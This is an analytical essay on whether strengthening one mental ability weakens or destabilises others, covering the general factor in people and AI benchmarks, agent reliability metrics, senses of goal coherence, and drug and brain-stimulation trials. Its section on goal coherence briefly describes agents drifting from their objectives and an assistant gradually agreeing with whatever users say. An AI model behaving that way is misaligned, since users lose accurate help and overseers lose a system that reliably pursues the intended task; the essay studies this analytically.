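# Do gains in one mental ability destabilise others? Evidence from human minds and AI systems

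## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

In a cognitive trade-off, more of one mental ability goes with less of another, other things being equal. Psychologists have looked for trade-offs in test scores, drug trials and people with unusual gifts. Computer scientists meet a similar problem in neural networks, where training on a new skill can damage an old one. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* cites earlier experiments showing that methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, helps people keep information in mind despite distraction but makes them worse at updating it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its language model o3, which was trained to work through problems at length before answering, made up facts about people more often than its weaker predecessor.

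A general law drawn from such cases would combine four claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. The law would be that strengthening one faculty (a mental ability that a test can measure separately, such as working memory, arithmetic or reading other people's intentions) weakens or unsettles the rest, and that an AI system whose abilities grow fast could end up with goals that conflict or lose their coherence.

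### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The most modest claim is that people, or AI models, with more of one faculty tend to have less of another. To check it, a researcher tests many people on both faculties and sees whether those who score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. People who do well on one test usually do well on most others, so the researcher also has to allow for overall ability, which could otherwise hide a real trade-off.

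Saying that raising one faculty causes a loss in another within the same person is a stronger claim. To test it, researchers have to intervene, measure both faculties before and after, and compare the results with a placebo or no treatment, because practice and tiredness also change scores. Drug trials often give each volunteer the drug on one day and the placebo on another, in random order. The comparison is easier in AI research, because researchers can copy a model, train one copy, leave the other alone and give both the same tests.

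We can't tell from differences between people whether improving one ability makes another worse. Suppose Ann remembers nine words from a list and solves nine sums, while Ben manages five of each. After both take a drug, Ann remembers ten words and solves eight sums, and Ben remembers six words and solves four sums. Ann is better than Ben at both tasks before and after the drug, yet the drug has improved each person's memory by one word and worsened their arithmetic by one sum.

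In Simpson's paradox, an association across a whole population can reverse within the groups or individuals that make it up. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a well-established example. People who respond faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Similarly, people with higher childhood intelligence tend to drink more in later life, but this does not mean that alcohol raises intelligence. A pattern across people is sure to hold within one person only if the data are ergodic, which means roughly that abilities are related in the same way in everyone and that these relationships do not change over time. Kievit and colleagues call this a very strict requirement and doubt that many data sets meet it. Claims about change in a person therefore need repeated measurements of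 that person, as *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* argues.

A further claim is that someone could have predicted the specific loss. This matters in practice because a developer or a doctor can guard against a loss only by knowing where to look. A proper forecast states, before anyone takes the measurements, which faculty will change, in which direction and by how much. Predicting only that something will suffer is too easy, because with twenty tests and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one test will appear to show a change by chance alone.

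Some evidence suggests that such forecasts can go badly wrong when they rest on differences between people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 work through nine tasks of perceptual speed and memory on about 100 days over six months. They then used each person's scores on eight tasks to predict how far that person's score on the ninth would be above or below their own average that day. Once long-term trends such as practice were removed, equations built from differences between people did no better on almost all the tasks than guessing the person's usual score. Equations built from the individual's own record did better. These results suggest that correlations from a large sample are a poor guide to one person's side effects, but they concern ordinary good and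 bad days, so we cannot infer from them what a drug or a training programme would do.

The last claim is that gains in one ability destabilise goals. An ability can decline while goals stay the same. Someone whose memory fails may still want what they wanted before, and a language model can get worse at French without any change in what it tends to pursue. Evidence for this claim has to come from choices and from behaviour over the course of a task, which ordinary ability tests do not record.

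All four claims apply to both people and machines, but a finding about one is not automatically evidence about the other. A human result is evidence about AI only where the mechanism behind it has a counterpart in the machine. Methylphenidate, for example, acts on chemical signalling in the brain, which a language model does not have.

### Losing an ability and unsettling it

A student who used to score 70 on every test might now score 60 every time, or might alternate between 50 and 90. The average falls in the first case but stays at 70 in the second, where the scores have become less consistent. Research on ageing has separate terms for these kinds of change. *Cognitive Intraindividual Variability and White Matter Integrity in Aging* uses "inconsistency" for rapid fluctuation from one trial to the next and "intraindividual change" for slow, fairly permanent alteration. In the question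 of whether gains in one mental ability destabilise others, "destabilise" properly refers to inconsistency, though people often use it for both.

In *Interindividual Differences in Cognitive Variability Are Ubiquitous and Distinct From Mean Performance*, Judd, Aristodemou and colleagues (2024) measured how much children's response times fluctuated. They analysed over seven million correct responses from 2,608 children aged six to eight, who did eleven kinds of task on a mathematics app. Children differed reliably in this on every task, so inconsistency is more than the measurement error psychologists long took it for. But a child who was erratic on one task was only slightly more likely to be erratic on another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.19, compared with 0.57 for average performance. If someone becomes less steady at one task, we can therefore infer little about their steadiness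 at others.

The two measures are still partly related. Children whose response times varied more on the working-memory tasks also tended to perform worse overall (a correlation of −0.55), though the link was weak for mathematical tasks (−0.16). These correlations compare different children, so they don't show what happens to a child's steadiness when one of that child's abilities improves.

The same distinction applies to AI agents, meaning language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an accuracy score cannot separate an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They measure outcome consistency by running each task repeatedly, computing (2*p* − 1)² from its success rate *p*, and averaging the results over all tasks.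 Two agents with 50% accuracy can therefore have different consistency scores. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, because every *p* is 1 or 0, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0.

Another common measure is pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes as the probability that *k* runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For five runs, the steady agent scores 50% and the erratic one about 3%. Some of that unsteadiness may come from outside the model, since an ambiguous instruction can also make results vary between runs.

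Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which seems to support the idea that ability brings instability. But models trained to reason were generally more reliable than models without such training, so the o3 case is not a general rule. The study also compares models that differ in many ways besides ability, so it cannot show that making a given model more capable made it less steady.

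### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. It combines the text so far with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is one reason the same question can get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off where they could, and still saw results vary from run to run.

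In a neural network, many skills share the same weights. Changing the weights to improve one skill may therefore damage another, which researchers call interference. It may also help the other skill, if the two need similar things. Faculties in the brain share machinery too, but we need evidence to tell whether brains suffer interference for the same reasons.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next words more probable. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions or working computer code. It uses far less data than pretraining but changes the same weights.

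In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Reasoning models are language models trained this way to write out long working before they answer.

The order of these stages matters for the question of goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that before reinforcement learning, a language model is not an optimiser, meaning a system that selects its actions to bring about some outcome. Developers have to train it to act like one and to pursue the outcomes that people intend. Either effort can fall short, so a model might competently pursue the wrong outcome, or it might have the right one but pursue it erratically.

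A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. When an agent loses track of its instructions halfway through a long job, its behaviour has changed along with the growing and changing text it is working from, without any new training. This differs from damage done by fine-tuning, even where the results look alike.

### Four senses of goal coherence

Goal coherence is the degree to which a system's choices and actions serve one consistent set of aims. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspected that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He asked six scientists to rank 60 living things, organisations and AI models by coherence, and put the question in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is free of "self-undermining behavior".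 The scientists' rankings often differed widely, whereas a separate group who ranked the same entities by intelligence largely agreed. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that his raters had understood the question differently. "Goal coherence" has at least four meanings that need to be kept apart.

One is consistency of preferences, which *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines by two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a system that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. When both hold, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. A system that prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot breaks the second condition. Someone could keep offering it the animal it prefers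 to the one it has, charging a small fee for each swap, until it ran out of money.

Some departures from this ideal are not defects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness. An agent can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked and still avoid exploitation, as long as it never accepts an offer it likes less than one it has already turned down. Preferences can also be consistent without being good, as in a system that always prefers more suffering to less.

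Coherence can also mean consistent behaviour across repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, a steady mistake, and variance, the scatter between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model picks the same wrong answer every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance. Because it is a share, it can rise while the model improves. A model with a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.25, while a better model with a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, has one of 0.80. Error-incoherence does not measure how often a model fails, and a high value does not mean that the model's successes are erratic.

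A system can be coherent in this sense without having consistent preferences. For example, a program might choose the parrot over the cat, the cat over the dog and the dog over the parrot in every one of a hundred runs. Its behaviour would be completely repeatable, but no utility function would fit it.

Stability can also mean holding a goal over time. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposed framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, describes this as sustaining objectives through the disturbances of a conversation until they are complete, revised or out of date. An assistant that drops a task because the user cancelled it meets this standard, but one that should give accurate information and gradually starts agreeing with whatever the user says does not. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for gradual departure from the original objective, and *A Taxonomy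 of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses that current agents still have over long interactions. Drift can be consistent, so a test of repeatability would give full marks to an agent that abandoned its task at the same point on every run.

Finally, the parts of a system may work against each other. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot with one module that decides the next few steps and another that plans the whole route. A slightly risky strip lies across the robot's way. The short-range module rates the strip as acceptable, the long-range module rates it as more dangerous, and no rule determines which rating prevails. The robot switches between the two ratings, wasting time and energy without committing to either path. Each module could rank every route consistently, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

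## Abilities that rise together: the general factor in people and in AI models

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different cognitive tests all correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. As Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, he later explained it by general intelligence, or *g*, a stable trait that cannot be observed directly but gives rise to the scores. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. It counts against the idea that abilities generally trade off between individuals, because people who did well on some tests would then tend to do badly on others. However, two abilities can correlate positively even when there is a trade-off between them.

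### The general factor in people

Researchers can summarise a positive manifold with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. Factor analysis is a similar method that considers only the variation the tests share. Both give a general factor, a single dimension on which each person has a score.

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. It takes only moderate correlations to produce a figure like that. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share is

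share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

so ten tests that correlate at 0.45 have a general factor of about 50%. With a correlation of 0.45, one test accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in another, which leaves plenty of room for people who are good with words and poor with shapes. The residual is what is left of a test score once the general factor has gone, and researchers who suspect a hidden trade-off usually look for it there.

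The general factor does not depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites work in which independently built test batteries gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. The general factor also predicts how well people do in education and at work. But it only summarises the correlations between test scores, and calculating it doesn't show why they exist. Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity in the mind that would explain it.

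### Three explanations for the correlations

The simplest explanation is that psychological *g* exists. Some property of the whole brain, such as how fast or efficiently it processes information, would then affect performance on every test.

Overlap between tests could produce the same correlations without any such property. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes, some of which are shared with other tests. If two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated processes and share six of them, their scores will correlate at 0.6, even though none of the processes is general intelligence.

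According to the theory of mutualism, abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more arguments, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out what more new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that van der Maas and colleagues took the mathematics from models of animal and plant populations in an ecosystem. Their equation for the growth of ability *i* is

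d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the current level of the ability and d*xᵢ*/d*t* is how fast it is growing. The first term is growth without outside help. It depends on a growth rate, *aᵢ*, and on *Kᵢ*, the level at which the person's limited resources would bring unaided growth to a halt. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, and *Mᵢⱼ* is the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*.

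Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. If a person has just two abilities, each with a limit of 10 and each helping the other with a strength of 0.5, both end up at 20, because 20 = 10 + 0.5 × 20. If the first limit were 13 instead, the first ability would reach 24 and the second 22, although the second ability's own limit is still 10. In a large group of people whose two limits are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the final abilities will correlate at 0.8, even though they have no common cause.

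The same equation can describe competition. If *M* is −0.5 in both directions, raising the first limit from 10 to 13 raises the first ability from 6.7 to 10.7 and lowers the second from 6.7 to 4.7. So whether a gain in one ability helps or harms another depends on the sign of *M*, which researchers have to determine from data.

Vocabulary and reasoning appear to help each other develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher scores in either ability gained more in the other. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a single general factor model or investment theory, another leading account of how abilities develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in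 Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same findings in 227 children aged six to eight. It also uses simulations to check that data like these could have favoured the rival models if those had been true.

These studies only observed people as they developed, so something else, such as good teaching, might have helped both abilities. Mutualism also does not require every ability to help every other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that the links can be weak, indirect or one-way.

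The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone improves one ability. If a common cause is responsible, practice on one test should not affect the others unless it changes the cause itself. If tests overlap, strengthening a shared process should help every test that uses it. Under mutualism, the gain should spread to other abilities over time. None predicts a loss in other abilities unless we add an assumption, such as a negative *M* or a fixed supply of something two abilities need.

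### The general factor in AI models

The same methods work on AI if we treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare their models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than in people.

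Larger collections of scores also have a dominant general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component that explained 79% across 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks. A model with several settings for how long it reasons counts as several configurations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79) than for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68). In Amin (2026), *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, scores for coding and scientific reasoning correlate at 0.72 across 34 leading models,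 and at 0.5 or higher in every subset tested.

Much of the agreement between AI benchmarks arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. A benchmark that covers only a few months of releases is more likely to rank models differently from other benchmarks.

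To allow for this, Krakauer measured how far each model's score was above or below the score expected from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall.

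Model size is another common influence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in AI scores is largely a proxy for the number of weights in a model. Larger models trained on more data improve across the board, and human populations have no equivalent. Krakauer adds that models learn from much of the same internet text and that developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. We therefore can't assume that the human explanations apply to AI models. A positive manifold among AI models might come from shared mechanisms, or just from companies spending more on everything each year.

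Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities need separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. A company in the contingent world could neglect mathematics, and its models would fall behind in that subject. This trade-off would come from the company's budget and could disappear with more money, so it would not mean that learning to program makes a model worse at mathematics.

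### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's own analysis gives some support to the contingent reading. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch regards this as modest evidence that skills transfer between tasks only to a limited extent.

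Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found two useful dimensions, using 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The first dimension tracks general strength, and all 133 benchmarks count in the same direction on it. The second has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. The second dimension does not rank models by strength, since it places Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the much newer GPT-5.5. Using each model's positions on the two dimensions, the researchers predicted hidden scores with a typical error of 4.6 points. Adding more dimensions made the predictions worse.

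Zhu mentions earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors, and explains that the number depends on the statistical rule as well as the data. By the usual test, Zhu's own data supported only one factor. But when Zhu hid one of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors explained 81% of the variance and a simple average explained 77%. The simple average did better with another family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well.

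Some abilities may also be missing from the usual benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles adapted from tests for human patients. The overall puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but accuracy on one part, abstract picture puzzles, was almost unrelated to that average (0.09). This figure is rough because so few models were tested, but it is still a reason to be careful about calling the first component "general", since the component covers only the abilities measured by the tests included.

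### How a positive correlation can hide a trade-off

Suppose that each person has a general ability, *G*, and a leaning, *d*, towards one of two tasks. The leaning might be time that someone spends practising one task and so cannot spend on the other. Their scores on the two tasks are

*x* = *G* + *d*

*y* = *G* − *d*

so every point that *d* adds to *x* comes off *y*. If *G* and *d* are independent, each score has a variance of Var*G* + Var*D*, where Var*D* is the variance of *d*, and the covariance between the scores is Var*G* − Var*D*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

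correlation = (Var*G* − Var*D*) / (Var*G* + Var*D*)

If general ability has a variance of 4 and leaning has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 0.6. The trade-off affects everyone, but the scores still rise together because people differ much more in general ability than in their leanings.

Among people whose *G* is 10, someone with a *d* of 1 scores 11 and 9, and someone with a *d* of −2 scores 8 and 12. Each person's scores add up to 20, so the correlation is −1. Real test scores also reflect measurement error and influences that affect only one test, which would bring both correlations closer to zero.

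Rearranging the formula shows how large a hidden trade-off could be: Var*D*/Var*G* = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 after allowing for release dates, which gives a ratio of about 0.17. In this simple model, the variance in leanings could be at most about a sixth of the variance in general ability, and less if some of the disagreement between benchmarks is noise. The AI scores are compatible with a trade-off of that size, but they don't show that one exists.

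### Why trade-offs appear among similar or elite cases

The correlation falls as members of a group become more alike on *G*, even if they don't match exactly. If Var*G* falls from 4 to 1 while Var*D* stays at 1, the correlation drops from 0.6 to zero. If Var*G* falls to 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.33. The trade-off is just as strong as before, but there is less variation in general ability to mask it.

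Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between the top AI models. As these models become more alike in overall ability, we should expect more cases where one is best at code and another at mathematics, even if specialising weakens other abilities no more than it did before.

Selection can also create the appearance of a trade-off where none exists. If you roll two dice many times and keep only the rolls that total ten or more, the numbers on the two dice correlate at −0.5, even though the dice have no effect on each other. This is because a four on one die qualifies only with a six on the other. For the same reason, a university that admits students on their combined marks in mathematics and languages may find that its best mathematicians are its weaker linguists. Among people with exactly the same total, the correlation between the two marks has to be −1,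 however the abilities are related.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar software, two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied on average. Their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42, and they differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. When two models tie overall, a lead on one task must be balanced by a deficit on others, so a profile like this would arise even if no skill interfered with another.

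Small differences between a model's abilities also matter more near the top. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses 1,000 language models' answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Ability on its science and technology questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest. Yet choosing the top 50 models by total score left out 22% of the models best suited to science and technology. Someone who looks only at the top models can therefore conclude that models are highly specialised, even though the two abilities rise together closely across the full set.

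The same caution applies to savants, who attract attention because one talent far exceeds their other abilities. It also applies to any comparison of autistic and psychotic traits that first removes what the two have in common.

One way to tell a real trade-off from an artefact is to match people or models on a measure of general ability (*G*) that does not include the two scores being compared. If the scores share only *G*, the correlation between them should be about zero, whereas a real trade-off should make it negative. The measure has to be accurate, because any remaining differences in *G* will raise the correlation. Even a clearly negative correlation would not show that improving one skill damages another.

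### Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs in AI models

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has weakened and that models have begun to trade off some abilities against others. Krakauer first compares models released in successive periods on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for the standard significance test. One unusual model in a group that small can change every correlation.

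The earlier part of the fall has better support. On the five core benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of those periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers taking different technical paths, such as training some models specially for code. But less variation in general ability would have the same effect. In the example with *G* and *d*, lowering Var*G* from 4 to 2 reduces the correlation from 0.6 to 0.33 with no new specialisation. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores have less room to differ as they approach 100%.

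Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, once general ability is removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

But removing a general factor itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in Krakauer's first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The remaining scores must then add up to zero. If a model is 4 points above its own average on one test, it must be 4 points below in total on the other four, an average of 1 point each.

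The same reasoning gives the size of the effect. If each of *k* residuals has variance *v* and the average covariance between them is *c*, the variance of their sum is *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*. The sum is always zero, so its variance is zero too, and therefore

average residual correlation = *c*/*v* = −1/(*k* − 1)

With five tests, this average is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Models with no trade-offs would produce the same average, so Krakauer's result is not evidence that improving one ability weakens another.

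The individual correlations may be more informative than their average. The residual correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, and −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. This suggests two loose groups of skills, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out familiar procedures. Krakauer points out that, on the four-benchmark set, four of the six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next. But all four were negative, and with four tests the calculation itself produces an average of −0.33, so this is weak evidence of a lasting trade-off.

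By contrast, when Krakauer removed the effect of release date but left general ability in place, even arithmetic and science scores correlated at 0.47. Models that did better at one than expected for their release date tended to do better at the other too.

A negative residual therefore describes a relative weakness, and a model with one could still outperform its predecessor at everything. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model scoring 160 overall, but less well at other things.

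Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general level in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. Earlier models scored well below their general level in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it. If that narrowing is real, Anthropic largely closed the gap in mathematics while keeping Claude's strength in software engineering, which would be hard to explain if strength in one required a fixed amount of weakness in the other.

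## Enhancing one ability in people: drugs, brain stimulation and their costs

Experiments with drugs and brain stimulation can show whether raising one ability lowers another, which correlations between test scores can't. Researchers change something in a volunteer's brain, then test the ability they hoped to improve, and careful researchers also test others. When the volunteers are healthy, this is called cognitive enhancement. Most of the experiments below use stimulants, such as methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), or stimulate the brain through the scalp with weak electric currents or magnetic pulses.

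An enhancement might push an ability past its most useful level, so that the person gets worse at the task they wanted help with. Or it might improve their performance on that task but weaken a different ability.

### When more focus makes people worse

Imagine someone going through boxes of old letters for mentions of an ancestor. Each box contains ten mentions, and fetching the next box takes five minutes. The reader finds the obvious mentions quickly and the rest more and more slowly. If *F*(*t*) is the share they have found after *t* minutes with a box, and *T* is the time it takes to fetch another, they find mentions at a rate of

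rate = 10 × *F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

If *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), the reader finds 45% of the mentions in a box in the first minute and 83% in three minutes. A restless reader who leaves each box after one minute finds about 45 mentions an hour. Staying for three minutes raises this to 63, but staying for nine lowers it to 43. The best time to stop is just under three minutes, when the rate of finding new mentions has fallen to the reader's overall average.

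A drug that made everyone persist three times as long would raise the restless reader's score from 45 to 63, but it would lower the score from 63 to 43 for the reader who already spent three minutes on each box. A graph of performance against persistence is shaped like an upside-down U. Many mental tasks involve similar decisions about when to stop one thing and start another, so such curves should be common.

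Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, describe a similar curve for neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. People usually perform best with medium levels, so the same dose can help one person and harm another. They call this the nonlinearity principle. In a brainstorming task that probably depends on dopamine, a neurotransmitter involved in movement and motivation, people who blink at a medium rate, which suggests a medium level of dopamine, did better than people who blink rarely or often. Putting people in a good mood, which probably raises dopamine, improved the scores of those who blinked rarely but made no difference to those in the middle. They also cite evidence that amphetamine improves performance in people who start low and impairs it in people who start high.

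The inverted U is hard to test because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a drug helps someone, they can be said to have started below the peak, and if it harms them, near or beyond it. To test the idea properly, researchers have to establish where each person is on the curve before giving them the drug. Blink rate is only an indirect sign of this, and the peak may be in a different place for each brain region.

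### Does a limited brain have to lose something?

Colzato and colleagues also propose a neural-competition principle. They argue that making one function more efficient must involve some loss in another, because brain cells and networks compete to process information and the brain has limited capacity. *Biasing neural network dynamics using non-invasive brain stimulation* (Wokke, Talsma and Vissers, 2015) suggests a more specific mechanism. Some brain networks oppose each other, so stimulation that excites one may inhibit the other.

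Colzato and colleagues support their principle with game theory, in which they say one party's gain corresponds to another's loss. This is true only of zero-sum games. Two people who trade can both gain, and vocabulary and reasoning seem to help each other develop.

If the brain's capacity is limited, a gain in one ability must reduce another only when the brain already uses all of its capacity and wastes none. Suppose a brain has 100 units of capacity and uses 40 for reading and 40 for arithmetic. Reading can take up the 20 spare units before arithmetic loses any. Even with no spare units, practice might let the brain do the same arithmetic with 30 units, which would free ten for reading. *Neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation is not a net zero-sum proposition* (Luber, 2014) gives the example of driving, which takes all of a beginner's concentration but very little of an experienced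 driver's.

Luber and a colleague reviewed 62 studies in which magnetic stimulation improved performance. In 26 of them, the stimulation seemed to work by disrupting a process that competed with the useful one. Some of these gains came with a clear loss. In one experiment, slow pulses to one side of the head made people better at spotting small rectangles on that side and worse on the other. In another, researchers disrupted a brain area that processes motion while volunteers searched for a target among other objects. They found it faster when motion was irrelevant and more slowly when they needed to use motion.

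In many of the 26 studies, though, Luber found it hard to identify a cost. In one, volunteers had to find an x that leaned in a different direction from the others. People tend to straighten the letters in their minds, which hides the difference, and they need many trials to overcome this habit. Volunteers who received magnetic stimulation beforehand were faster immediately, presumably because it had suppressed the habit. Luber doubts that temporarily losing an unhelpful habit counts as a cost.

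In the other studies, the stimulation seemed to add to the resources available for the task. A person can decide faster by settling for less evidence, which leads to more mistakes, or by extracting evidence more efficiently, which does not. When sleep-deprived volunteers received magnetic stimulation to a brain area that processes objects, they responded much faster without becoming less accurate. However, restoring normal performance in tired people may be easier than improving performance in rested people.

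We can't tell from the count of 26 out of 62 how often gains come without losses. The review covered only studies that had found an improvement, and a study that tests only one ability cannot reveal a loss in another. Colzato and colleagues make the same point, and add that a loss may escape notice if the gain was too small. Both cautions are reasonable, but they make the neural-competition principle hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any missing loss by saying that nobody tested for it.

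### What evolution suggests about costs

Evolution is another reason to expect costs. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pose the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if a proposed change would be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If better memory were purely beneficial and easy to produce, we should already have evolved it.

The challenge rests on an argument about diminishing returns. Suppose that two abilities share 100 units of some resource and that performance in each is the square root of its units. An even split gives the highest possible total, with each ability scoring 7.1. Moving 14 units to the first ability raises its score to 8 but lowers the second's to 6, a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 1.1. If the split started at 36 and 64, the same move would raise the first score by 1.1 and lower the second by only 0.9. A shift in either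 direction therefore loses more than it gains if natural selection has already found the best balance, but it can be worthwhile if that balance is wrong for our purposes.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, set out three kinds of answer to the challenge. One is that circumstances have changed. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a burden when food was scarce. A treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories would have done many of our ancestors more harm than good, but plenty of people would welcome it now.

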